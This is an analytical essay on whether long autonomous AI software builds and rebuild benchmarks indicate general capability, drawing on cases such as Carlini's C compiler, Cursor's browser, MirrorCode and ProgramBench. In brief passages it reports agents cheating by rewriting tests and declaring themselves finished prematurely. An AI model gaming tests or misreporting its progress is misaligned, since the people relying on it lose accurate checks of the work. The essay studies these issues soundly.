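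Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested independence with a simple task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total as words came up. The models had all the facts and the full plan, so they only had to carry it out. Most got the first step right almost every time, but the best of the open models in the main experiment, answering without written reasoning, had less than an even chance of being entirely right after 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong answers earlier in the conversation, the models made more mistakes. Models that reason in writing before they answer were largely unaffected, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Failure on a long task is therefore weak evidence that a model can't reason, since it may only have made a mistake while following a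 plan it understood.

Sinha and colleagues also use the compounding formula to calculate how many steps an agent can complete before its chance of a perfect run falls to half. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects itself, the number is about ln(0.5)/ln(*p*). That is 69 steps at 99% reliability, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. For the 10,000-step project, an improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% would raise the chance of success from 0.005% to 37%, and 99.999% would raise it to 90%. An agent that got slightly better at small steps could therefore go from almost always failing at large projects to usually completing them. Someone who saw only the finished projects might easily mistake that for a new kind of ability.

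*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes how language models solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. The researchers split the work into the smallest possible steps and had models vote on each one. Because the solution follows a simple, well-known rule, the length of the run shows almost nothing about general ability.

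How often agents repair their errors depends on the agent and on what it can check its work against. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, recovered from about 19% of its faulty steps in tasks that involved a series of tool requests. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude review the records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover. Most of the runs were also attempts to answer research questions, where contrary evidence is much easier to overlook than a failed software test.

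Real failures don't follow the simple formula very closely. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls independent errors a useful starting assumption that the evidence has not confirmed. In one test, agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop in some runs and rarely got out. A full context window didn't explain when this happened.

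The table matters for the software test because the repair rate depends on more than the model. An excellent test suite may move an agent from the top of the table to near the bottom. If the agent then completes 10,000 steps, its success is partly due to the tests.

### The gap between 50% and 90%

The same reasoning applies when people measure tasks by human working time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate, and radioactive atoms decay in the same way. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person one day would have a 25% chance of completing one that takes two days.

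Under this model, the 50% time horizon is about 6.6 times as long as the 90% one (ln(0.5)/ln(0.9)). An agent that completed half of all projects lasting a working year, or 2,000 hours, would complete 90% of those lasting about 300 hours. Ord found that the model fitted METR's data on research and engineering tasks about as well as the more complicated curve METR had used. This fit also suggested that the agents of the time weren't very good at recovering from mistakes.

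Ord changed his mind in February 2026. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* describes a new analysis that let the hazard rise or fall during a task, with a number *k* to describe the change. A constant hazard gives *k* = 1, and lower values mean that failure becomes less likely as the task goes on. *k* was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. With *k* = 0.6, the 50% horizon is about 23 times the 90% horizon. Ord warns that the data can't settle what happens at very high success rates. Two curves that fit about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

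An even wider gap could mean that the hazard falls steeply, so that agents which get through the early stages seldom fail later. It could also mean that some projects suit agents much better than others of the same length, a possibility Ord raised in 2025. Even if each task has its own constant hazard, averaging over easy and hard tasks produces a hazard that seems to fall.

An agent that always succeeds at half of all year-long projects and always fails at the other half would have a 50% horizon of a year, even though chance plays no part in any single project. Rerunning it on a project it had failed would waste money, and we could infer little about the next project from one success unless we knew what the two had in common. Repeated runs of the same project could show whether an agent's failures come from chance or from differences between projects. If they come from differences between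 projects, the agent will succeed nearly every time on some and hardly ever on others.

A wide gap is therefore a reason to ask which kinds of project an agent can do, but it doesn't prove that the agent's ability is narrow. The human figure of 0.37 also implies a wide gap, of about 160 times. However, METR's human curve combines people with different levels of skill, which would widen the gap even if each person had a constant hazard.

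### Tasks an agent can check for itself

Large software projects greatly impressed Ryan Greenblatt, but he also makes the most developed argument against treating them as evidence of general capability. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE stands for software engineering), he picks out software tasks that can be verified easily and with few resources, and that need few ideas that aren't already on the internet. On these tasks, an agent can write a test suite, or use an existing one, and keep changing its program until the tests pass. Any bad decisions it makes along the way are rarely fatal because failing tests expose them.

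Easy verification also helps during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Tests can provide the score automatically. So the tasks that best suit an agent in use are also the easiest for its developer to train it on.

Greenblatt ranks tasks by how easily someone can check them:

1. Tasks that the agent can check cheaply while it works.
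2. Tasks that developers can check for training or grading, but that the agent can't easily check for itself.
3. Tasks that are harder for anyone to check.

The bakery's payroll program could be at any of these levels. If the agent has three years of payslips to compare its results with, the task is at the first level. If only the graders have the payslips, it is at the second, and if the owner can only judge whether the program seems right, it is at the third. Greenblatt's impression is that performance differs much more between the first two levels than between the second and third. Since developers can reward success at both of the first two levels, this suggests that being able to check its own work helps an agent more than training on reliably scored tasks does.

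He treats coming up with ideas separately. Much software consists of many ordinary tasks that an agent can do one after another. Software that depends on clever algorithms, or on many computers working at once, is harder to improve bit by bit because someone has to think of a good overall structure.

Greenblatt estimated that on 1 March 2026 the 50% time horizon for easily verified tasks needing little ideation was between a month and several years. The estimate assumed good scaffolding and spending about as much on the agent as a person would cost. He based it partly on his own projects and partly on other people's demonstrations. It was roughly 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected it to be about four times. He put the 90% horizon far lower.

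For the end of 2026, Greenblatt predicted a 50% horizon of years to decades and a 90% horizon closer to hours or days than months. If we take one working year for the first and one eight-hour day for the second, the 50% horizon is 250 times as long as the 90% horizon. With a constant hazard, it would be 6.6 times as long. Greenblatt thinks the 50% figure mostly reflects differences between tasks rather than random failure on any one of them. This is close to the imaginary agent that always succeeds at half of its projects, so one huge success is a poor guide to what else the agent can do, even within software.

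Some people dispute that a good verifier makes a success much less impressive. Willison quotes Paul Dix on a million-line AI translation of a program into another language. Critics had said the job was easy because the AI could compare its work with the original. Dix called this "selling this entire thing short" and argued that, with a verification system and proper direction, AI can keep refining very sophisticated software until it works. That ability is remarkable, but it is limited to work for which somebody can build the verification system, and even in software that may be harder than it looks. When Cloudflare used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular website framework, B-List reports that the agents missed some of the original's tests, including one for whether a security feature failed safely.

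Large software projects shortened Greenblatt's timelines partly because he had not expected models to manage them yet. He concluded that models were more capable, and their training more effective, than he had thought. He also saw signs that progress speeds up as agents get better at recovering from mistakes, since an agent that could always recover would have no limit on the length of its tasks. Better scaffolds also seemed able to get more out of existing models. Finally, models that are very good at this kind of software could speed up AI research, although most of that research needs expensive experiments or good judgement.

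These considerations, together with stronger new models and an expected increase in computing power, raised Greenblatt's probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. He therefore treated all the evidence as a little more than twice as likely if automation was coming by then as if it was not. This is a large change for a forecast, but much weaker than the claim that only a generally capable system could have built the software. Greenblatt still found that AI had poor judgement in many areas, and that its judgement was improving considerably more slowly than its general ability to act as an agent.

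### What would count against each side

Although Ruthenis and Greenblatt reach different conclusions, both expected reinforcement learning to work where results are easy to verify. Ruthenis pointed out that a program can pass its tests without doing what the user intended, and that agents sometimes cheat by rewriting the tests. He went further than Greenblatt in expecting agents to break down on complex codebases, so a large, working program built without help is evidence against that prediction, even if it came with a perfect test suite. Refuting his broader claim about templates would require an agent to do the same for a novel problem, though he wrote that if AI solved mathematics, that might invalidate the rest of his predictions.

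Newman thought it would be far off the trend for any AI in March 2028 to carry out large research projects independently, across many subjects, about as well as a human researcher and at a competitive cost. His claim that large projects need different skills would also be in doubt if agents trained only on month-long projects were good at projects a hundred times as long, including at deciding what to build.

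Greenblatt's forecast is for the end of December 2026. A 50% horizon of only a few weeks at that point would show that he had overestimated how much easy verification helps an agent. Testing the forecast properly would require a representative set of year-long projects, which would be expensive to collect and run. His explanation is a separate claim, and it would be wrong if agents did just as well on work that nobody could easily check.

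One experiment could test all three views. Researchers could have an agent attempt small and large projects several times under each of three conditions: the agent can see the tests, only the graders can see the same tests, or there are no tests and future users would have to judge the result. If Greenblatt is right, success should drop sharply from the first condition to the second, whatever the project's size. If Ruthenis or Newman is right about size, agents should do worse on the large projects even when they can see every test.

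## Single demonstrations: a compiler, a browser and other large builds

During 2026, several people set agents to work on large programs and published accounts of the results. Like a doctor's case report on a single patient, such an account can prove that something is possible and help explain how it happened, but it can't show how often it would happen. Suppose an agent completes a project in its only attempt. An agent with a 5% success rate would have a 5% chance of doing that, so by the usual standard in statistics the result is compatible with any success rate from 5% upwards. The problem is worse if people mostly publish successes. If twenty teams each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%.

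### Carlini's C compiler

Carlini has given the same compiler project to models throughout the Claude 4 series. Early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. The run that Carlini published in February 2026 used Opus 4.6. The earlier failures make this case more useful than most because they suggest that the stronger model mattered, although the tests may have improved too.

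Carlini asked for a compiler for the C programming language, written in another language, Rust, and compatible with GCC, the long-established free C compiler. It had to work without outside libraries and compile the Linux kernel. Carlini specified a few aspects of the design, such as an intermediate form of the code that the compiler could optimise in several passes, but left the details to the agents.

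Each time the loop restarted one of the sixteen agents, the new session began in an isolated environment with its own copy of the code and the notes from earlier sessions. The agent usually picked the most obvious next problem. Git, which stores the project's history, accepted only one claim file for each task, so a second agent trying to claim the same task had to pick a different one. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its claim.

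No agent was in charge, though a few had standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code or criticising the design as an experienced Rust programmer might. Carlini also adapted the tests to the model's weaknesses. For example, agents would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them.

The claims were no use once every agent was stuck on the same bug in the Linux kernel. Carlini, rather than the agents, thought of what may have been the cleverest step in the project, which was to separate the faults using GCC, an established compiler. The new test system chose files at random for GCC to compile and left the rest to the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files left to the agents' compiler. If it failed, the system could switch some of those files to GCC and try again, which narrowed down the fault. With one faulty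 file among 1,000, halving the remaining files each time would find it in about ten builds.

The agents worked for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler has about 100,000 lines. It can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor, as well as well-known programs such as the SQLite database and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It also has serious faults:

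- **16-bit code.** PC processors start up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in it. The agents' compiler produced over 60, so it calls GCC for this part.
- **Assembler and linker.** These tools turn a compiler's output into a finished program. The agents' versions were still buggy, so Carlini's demonstration used GCC's.
- **Slow output.** Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all of its optimisations off.
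- **Coverage.** It fails on some projects, so it can't simply replace an ordinary compiler.
- **Regressions.** Near the end, new features and repairs often broke things that had worked before. Carlini added stricter automatic checks and tried hard to fix several of the remaining faults, with only partial success.

The regressions are the most informative result about large projects. If each change is likely to undo earlier work, an agent can keep working indefinitely without getting closer to finishing. Carlini thought the compiler had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do.

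Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler toolkit, reviewed the compiler's code and history in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He compared the compiler to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, and saw nothing novel in it. The first major change to the code already contained the basic architecture, and the agents kept the parts consistent as the compiler grew. Lattner considered this real progress over earlier tools, which wrote code a function at a time. But he also found design choices that helped the compiler pass its tests without solving the general problem, and concluded that it wouldn't do well far beyond those tests.

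Lattner thinks compilers suit language models unusually well, because they have orderly layers, consistent names and clear signs of success or failure. The models' training data also includes many compilers. Carlini calls the project a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access, but they could still have drawn on compiler code from training. Lattner believes that Claude in effect translated large parts of GCC and LLVM into Rust. He doesn't consider this a fault, since he learned from GCC himself when he built an earlier compiler. That is a fair judgement of the work, but relying on existing designs makes the compiler weaker evidence that an agent could design something nobody had built.

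People would need far less time to write a comparable first version of a C compiler than the 37 years they have spent on GCC, which some admirers compared with the agents' two weeks. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a reply from Steve Sinofsky, who pointed out that GCC already worked for the C of its day in 1987. People spent the following decades supporting new versions of the language and new processors, and improving optimisation.

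### Cursor's browser

In January 2026 Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, announced that its agents had built a web browser, FastRender. The agents had run for about a week on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Cursor first tried letting agents of equal rank organise themselves, as Carlini's did. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin says the agents shared one file that listed who was doing what, and had to lock it before changing it. Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Removing the locks helped, but the agents still avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes, because none was responsible for the whole project. Carlini's agents may have managed better because each claim on a task was a separate file, so they didn't have to wait for a single lock, and because failing tests showed them what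 to do next.

Lin, the engineer who ran the project, then gave the agents different roles. Planners studied the code, created tasks, and could appoint other planners for particular areas. Each worker completed one task without having to consider the others. At the end of each cycle, another agent, the judge, decided whether to continue. *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's longer account from February, adds that the judge turned out to be unnecessary. In the final design, workers report their results to the planner that set the task, along with anything uncertain or unexpected.

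At the peak, about 2,000 agents were working at once. Lin told Willison (2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*) that he could stop the agents but not steer them. Each run was therefore strictly autonomous, but people rewrote the instructions between runs. Agents told to implement the web standards spent too long on features that few sites use, and they neglected speed until people set explicit time limits. The first version had an architecture that could never have grown into a full browser, which Lin blamed on the original instructions. Lin wrote that "taste, judgement, and direction came from humans".

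Estimates of the browser's size vary widely. Lin first reported more than a million lines of code. R&D World quotes a figure of 1.3 million in six days, Willison put it at about 1.6 million, and nindalf, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quotes Cursor's chief executive as saying more than 3 million. The code kept changing, and a count can include or leave out copies of other people's libraries, which could explain much of the difference.

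Cursor's announcement didn't include instructions for building the browser. Two days later, the programmer embedding-shapes tried to build it anyway and got 34 errors, then checked the last 100 versions and found none that built cleanly (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026). Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, replied that the errors had since been resolved.

By 19 January the browser did build. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a comment on Lin's post of the same name, Willison (2026) reports that it displayed Google's home page mostly correctly, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge stray plus sign. Willison's blog was legible, but one quotation mark was repeated in the wrong places. A few days later Lin showed the browser loading Wikipedia and CNN, a little slowly. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, didn't work because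 an agent had switched off the unfinished engine that runs it.

The two checks are consistent. Cursor deliberately let agents upload code with small errors, because requiring perfect code had led many agents to try to fix the same typo. Lin recommends a final clean-up before any release, and Cursor evidently announced the browser before doing one. When a commenter asked whether a person or an agent had fixed the build, others found signs that Cursor's agent had helped, and also found changes from several other accounts. The version Willison tried may therefore include some human repairs.

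Cursor's chief executive had also described the rendering engine, the part that turns a page's code into what appears on the screen, as "from-scratch". But nindalf found that the browser relied on existing libraries to read web pages and style sheets, two of them from Servo, an open-source browser project. It also used an existing JavaScript engine and, for some of the page layout, a library called Taffy. Lin said that the agents had chosen almost all of the libraries, and that the instructions had never specified what they must write themselves. One agent had added the existing JavaScript engine to avoid waiting for the agents that were writing one. Those agents were building theirs from a parser that Lin had written as a personal project.

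Lin denied that the agents had merely connected other people's libraries. Gregory Terzian, a browser developer, agreed with him but called the result "a uniquely bad design". For example, the process that decides when to redraw a page didn't follow the web standards, although the agents had copies of many of them. If Terzian is right, the agents did a lot of original work but got a central part of it wrong. He thinks AI could help build a browser engine if human experts set the patterns for it to follow.

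Bill Chen, an engineer at OpenAI, drew a much larger conclusion. He told Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, that the length of a task that a system can do coherently by itself is a "very good indicator of how intelligent and how general a system is". The browser doesn't support this well, because the agents ran for a week without completing it. The length of the work they completed matters more than the length of the run, which a scaffold can extend indefinitely. Carlini's loop, for example, never stops by itself.

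Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) estimates that people would need about 110 person-years to write that much Rust. This exceeds the 100 person-years that Newman set as the mark for full automation, but the estimate is based on the amount of code, so it would be just as high if much of the code were unnecessary.

Some evidence suggests that much of FastRender's code was unnecessary. Embedding-shapes, annoyed by the publicity around FastRender, spent three days steering a single agent and produced a browser with 20,000 lines of code and no outside Rust libraries, though it relies on the operating system to draw text and images. Willison (2026) found in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it displayed his blog almost correctly, with one image missing. FastRender's agents were attempting more, including a JavaScript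 engine. Still, one person with one agent matched much of what visitors to a simple page would notice, using about a fiftieth as much code as Lin's lowest count for FastRender.

Cursor's agents were also working on other projects in January. The Decoder lists an imitation of Excel with 1.6 million lines of code, a Windows 7 emulator with 1.2 million and a tool for Java programmers with 550,000, but line counts don't measure how well the software works.

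### Greenblatt's undisclosed projects

Greenblatt used his own scaffold to run two software projects that he estimates would take 3 to 30 person-years. In his post for Redwood Research, he judges that the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. By these estimates, the agents did at most a third of the work, and possibly less than a hundredth.

In one project, the agents' program matched or nearly beat a large closed-source program in some respects, but it had bugs, lacked some features and was worse in other ways. Greenblatt expected the second project's program to be impressive but mostly inferior to the best open-source program of its kind. The code in both projects was poor. Nobody else can check these results because he hasn't named the programs.

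Greenblatt spent one to two hours writing guidance on what to aim for, which measures of progress to use and what infrastructure to build on. He has reused much of it for other tasks. He also had to nudge the agents occasionally, because they tended to declare themselves finished before attempting serious improvements. They lost sight of priorities and forgot to clean up their code, even though the instructions told them to. He thinks 15 minutes of human tips a day would have helped a lot, since many of the mistakes were obvious to someone who barely knew the project. However, the agents weren't especially good at taking advice.

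Greenblatt ran his tasks several times with different instructions and settings, and says the results were surprisingly similar. This is some evidence of repeatability, which the accounts of the compiler and the browser don't provide.

He also tried the same set-up on an AI research problem where progress was easy to measure but other people had already found most of the obvious improvements. The agents made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. They were bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them, and mostly made small adjustments. So a good verifier alone wasn't enough for the agents to make months' worth of progress.

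### Builds from the second half of 2026

By August, building a compiler had become far cheaper. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a C compiler, written by agents in 219,676 lines of Rust, that took 123 hours and cost $44.38. The agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a low-priced Chinese model. Each worked within one folder of the project and could pass parts of its job to other agents. A parent agent accepted a change only after reviewing it and the test results.

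This arrangement was meant to prevent the kind of regression that Carlini struggled with, and some evidence suggests it did. The researchers tested the compiler on the same 100 randomly generated programs at three points. It passed 61 at first and 93 after repairs, and the other seven timed out under an established compiler too. All 93 still passed after a later revision. That is only one recheck, though, and the compiler's test suites included SQLite but not the Linux kernel, where Carlini's agents got stuck. People supplied the suites, set the milestones and began the second phase.

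In November, Martin Monperrus of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm addressed another gap in Carlini's compiler, its dependence on GCC's assembler and linker. In *TinyMonOS*, Monperrus (2026) had one agent write a small operating system and every tool needed to build it. GCC compiled only the first version of the tools, which then compiled their own source code to make a second version. The second version did the same to make a third. The second and third were identical, byte for byte, which shows that the final tools no longer depended on GCC's way of generating code. It doesn't prove that the tools are correct, since a compiler can reproduce its own mistakes.

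The operating system took 35 minutes and the tools another 6.2 hours of the agent's time. Monperrus chose the goals, answered a few questions and wrote no code. The whole system is tiny beside Linux, with fewer than 12,000 lines and the ability to do only one thing at a time, but its parts depend heavily on one another. While building it, the agent found and fixed 113 defects, or about one for every 100 lines. Forty-five of them produced no error message. In one case, typing the letter *b* acted as a backspace, which the agent discovered only because a test compared the screen's contents with the expected output.

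The agent had to write and repair those tests as well as the system. The tests had 12 defects, the worst of which made a test report success after a failure.

The most striking of the later builds is another browser. Since early October, Rašić, a software developer, has had Claude write it using only the unused part of a $100-a-month subscription. *AI is building me a web browser* (Rašić, 2026) reports that after seven weeks the browser had about 400,000 lines of Rust, plus 500,000 lines of tests. Rašić, who can't read Rust and has never looked at the code, tells Claude which websites should work but makes no technical decisions. If Claude asks about one, Rašić always tells it to do whatever it recommends.

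The rules forbid copying code from existing browsers or using a finished engine, but Claude may run a test page in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, and imitate the result. On a page of the BBC's site, Claude's browser placed all 2,745 elements within two pixels of where Chromium puts them. It has its own JavaScript engine, and Rašić regularly uses it to read websites, though it struggles with complicated web applications.

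Rašić made one important decision about how to organise the work, which was to order Claude to finish one feature at a time. In the first few days, Claude had split the job among many agents, which edited the same files and used up tokens resolving their conflicts. The project has gone smoothly since the change. Cursor needed elaborate roles to keep hundreds of agents productive, but building a browser didn't require that many agents. Rašić's main model, Opus 5.5, was also much newer than the ones Cursor used in January.

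### Cost per line

Carlini's agents cost about 20 cents per line of the finished compiler. They produced 140 million output tokens, or 1,400 for each of those lines. A line of code is typically about ten tokens long, so roughly 99% of the output was something else, such as reasoning, commands, notes and code that later sessions replaced.

| Build | Lines of code | Cost of the models | Cost per line |
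|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | Over 3 million | Several million dollars (outside estimate) | Roughly a dollar or more |
| Carlini's compiler | 100,000 | Just under $20,000 | 20 cents |
| Rašić's browser | 400,000, excluding tests | $7,000–10,000 at list prices | About 2 cents |
| Huang and colleagues' compiler | 219,676 | $44.38 | 0.02 cents |

The figure for Cursor is the least certain. Software Improvement Group cites an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion tokens, input and output combined. That is 150 to 300 times as many tokens per line of code as Carlini's project used. None of the figures includes the cost of people's time, which in Carlini's case means most of the work on the tests.

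The cost per line fell about a thousandfold in the six months between the two compilers. The price of comparable work probably fell less, since only Carlini's compiler had to build Linux. Cost per line also looks better when code is bloated. Carlini had an agent merge duplicate code, which improved the compiler but raised its cost per line. During the later compiler project, an agent mistakenly uploaded a 74,107-line file of machine-generated text, which lowered the cost per line until the agent's parent deleted the file three seconds later.

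### How much people helped

The table grades how much people helped in each of the four ways. "Heavy" means people, or software they had already written, supplied most of what the agents needed, and "light" means the agents supplied most of it themselves.

| Build | Specification | Verifier | Scaffold | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini's compiler | Heavy: the C language, GCC's behaviour, some design | Heavy: test suites, GCC, new tests for new problems | Moderate: a simple loop with special roles | Moderate: changes to the tests during the work |
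| Cursor's browser | Heavy: web standards and repeatedly revised instructions | Moderate: reference images and Rust's own checks | Heavy: several redesigns by engineers | None during a run, heavy between runs |
| Greenblatt's projects | Moderate: one to two hours of guidance | Moderate: measures of progress that he chose | Moderate: his own, but reusable | Light: occasional nudges |
| Huang and colleagues' compiler | Heavy: the C standard and compatibility with an existing compiler | Heavy: outside test suites | Heavy: a purpose-built system, also used on other projects | Light: milestones and a second phase |
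| TinyMonOS | Light: short statements of goals | Light: tests that the agent wrote | Light: one standard coding agent | Light: new goals and a few answers |
| Rašić's browser | Moderate: a list of websites, and Chromium to imitate | Moderate: the agent's own tests, many using Chromium | Light: a subscription and some ground rules | Light: requests as a user, and one decision about organisation |

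The agents in the two November projects clearly had less help than Carlini's or Cursor's did. But TinyMonOS is small, and the evidence that Rašić's browser works well comes mainly from the person it was built for. The models used in both projects also had plenty of published operating systems and browsers to learn from during training. Rašić's Claude could consult a working browser whenever it was unsure what a page should look like, and it wouldn't have that help with a kind of program that didn't exist yet.

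## Controlled benchmarks: rebuilding whole programs

A benchmark can show how often agents succeed, which a single demonstration can't. Every model gets the same programs to build, the same scaffold and the same pass mark, and the researchers publish the failures as well as the successes. They also decide in advance what the agent will be given to work with, so there is less to dispute than there was with Cursor's browser.

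Early benchmarks of this kind gave the model much of the program's design. For Commit0, in 2024, researchers deleted the code inside every function of 54 Python libraries and had a model write the missing code. NL2Repo-Bench instead gave the agent a prose description and left it to create the files and folders. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) object that the description still sets out the structure of the code, so neither benchmark tests whether a model can decide how to divide a program into parts.

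SWE-AGI leaves more of the design to the agent, though its designers still set the interface, the list of functions that other programs will call. The agent gets a published standard and implements it in MoonBit, a programming language with little public code to imitate. Each task needs 1,000 to 10,000 lines of core code, which would take an experienced developer weeks to months to write. The agent can run some of the tests as it works, but the final score comes from hidden ones.

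Two benchmarks from 2026, MirrorCode and ProgramBench, use a working program as the specification and let the agent organise the new code in any way. Their designs are very similar, but their results at first seemed to support opposite conclusions.

### How a MirrorCode task works

Epoch AI developed MirrorCode with METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, and released it in June 2026. It has 25 programs, including Unix utilities, tools for biologists, compression software and interpreters for programming languages. All of them run from a command line, so their output is text. Epoch AI runs each task like this:

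1. The agent gets a copy of the original program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation and some of the tests.
2. It has to write the new program in a language that the researchers choose. For the public ranking this is usually Go, which is widely used, or Ada, which has far less published code.
3. The agent has no internet access, so it can't look up the original source code or download libraries.
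4. While working, it can run its program against the visible tests as often as it likes and see the score.
5. When the agent submits its code, the researchers copy it to a separate environment that doesn't contain the original. A program that secretly passed its work to the original would therefore fail.
6. The new program's output must match the original's exactly, including its error messages, on both the visible and the held-out tests.

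Under exact matching, one misplaced space fails a test, but the agent can always check its output and nobody has to judge whether an answer is good enough. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast recorded before the release, Tom Adamczewski, the engineer who led the work on MirrorCode, says agents can keep working for many times the length of their context window because the task is specified so precisely that they know roughly how much is left to do.

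The budgets are also unusually large. Many software benchmarks cap spending at between $1 and $10 per task. The MirrorCode paper allowed a billion tokens for each attempt at a small or medium program and set no time limit. The public ranking allows 10 billion tokens but only seven days, so the 19-day run that Epoch AI reported at the launch would have exceeded the time limit.

### The results at launch

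Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at launch, with 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI thinks the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simple programs, such as a calendar utility. Even when a model failed, it usually passed at least 90% of the tests.

The results look better when each program is judged by its best run from any model. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the paper's totals: 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run that passed over 99% of the tests. No run reached 99% on the other four. The hardest program was ruff, which checks and reformats Python code. Models also struggled with a mathematics package and a library that checks whether emails are genuine.

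The rebuild of gotree, the biology toolkit, is among the near misses, failing one of 2,001 tests. It took Opus 4.7 14 hours and cost $251. If Epoch AI is right that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 working hours, the rebuild cost between 37 cents and about $3 per hour of human work. The estimate of human time is the least reliable part of this calculation. Before the release, Adamczewski said that such estimates for MirrorCode were guesses, with no data on people doing the tasks.

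Accounts differ on whether any model rebuilt one of the largest programs. The Decoder reports that none did, but the paper, as quoted by Clark, says that Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code. The two may define success differently. The paper also describes gotree as successfully rebuilt, although the best versions failed a test, and the same may be true of pkl. Even a rebuild that failed a test would be progress, because the best models couldn't finish pkl in earlier experiments with up to about a billion tokens.

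The number of lines in the original program can also be a poor guide to how hard it is to rebuild. One MirrorCode program, qsv_select, selects and reorders the columns of a table and has a line count of 87,000. It appears from its name to be one command from a larger toolkit called qsv, so the count probably includes a lot of code that the agent didn't need to reproduce.

The 56% seems to cover all 25 programs, because The Decoder's breakdown of the results includes the small ones. Epoch AI's public ranking uses only the 15 medium and large programs, each in two languages, with three attempts at each of the 30 tasks. Dropping the small, easy programs should lower a model's score, while the tenfold larger token budget should raise it, so Epoch AI warns against comparing scores from the ranking with those in the paper.

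Neither version has many programs. If a model always succeeds or always fails on a given program, a score of 56% on 25 programs has a standard error of about 10 percentage points as an estimate of its score on similar programs. MirrorCode is therefore much better at showing roughly what models can do than at measuring small differences between them. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since June.

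### ProgramBench's zero

Yang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published ProgramBench seven weeks before MirrorCode came out. Its 200 programs range from 212 lines to 2.7 million and include the database SQLite, the video software FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. As in MirrorCode, an agent can run the original program but not read its source code, has the documentation, and works without the internet.

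None of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested fully rebuilt any program. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on six programs (3%). GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't reach 95% on any. Less than a week later, on 12 May, Lieret (2026) announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had solved one task at each of its two highest effort settings, once in C and once in Python.

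The tests came from an AI agent too. For each program, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the source code, tried many inputs and recorded the outputs. It tracked which lines of the original its tests had run and wrote more tests for the lines they had missed. This produced almost 250,000 tests.

An automatically written test can be worthless, for example if it checks only that the program finishes without crashing. Yang and colleagues therefore ran the tests on a dummy program that did nothing useful. On average, the dummy passed 18.5% of the tests when the agent wrote them without quality checks, and 3.7% when an automatic checker flagged weak tests for rewriting. The researchers then deleted every test that the dummy still passed.

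Some models did little work on each program. GPT-5.4 typically used 17 commands per program and wrote nearly all of its code in one go. In about 40% of its runs, it never changed a file after creating it. Software as complex as a database is unlikely to work when written this way without corrections.

### Why the two benchmarks disagreed

Opus 4.7 did best on both benchmarks, so the difference must come mostly from how the researchers set them up.

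| | MirrorCode (paper) | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can see | About two-thirds | None |
| Limit on each attempt | A billion tokens, except for large programs | 6 hours and 1,000 steps |
| Programming language | Assigned | The agent's choice |
| Example of cost with Opus 4.7 | $251 for gotree | $3.81 per program on average |
| Fully rebuilt at release | 17, counting the best run by any model | 0, with one run per model |

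Program size explains some of the difference, because ProgramBench's largest programs are far bigger than pkl. But half of its programs have at most 8,635 lines, fewer than gotree, and at release the models didn't fully rebuild any of those either.

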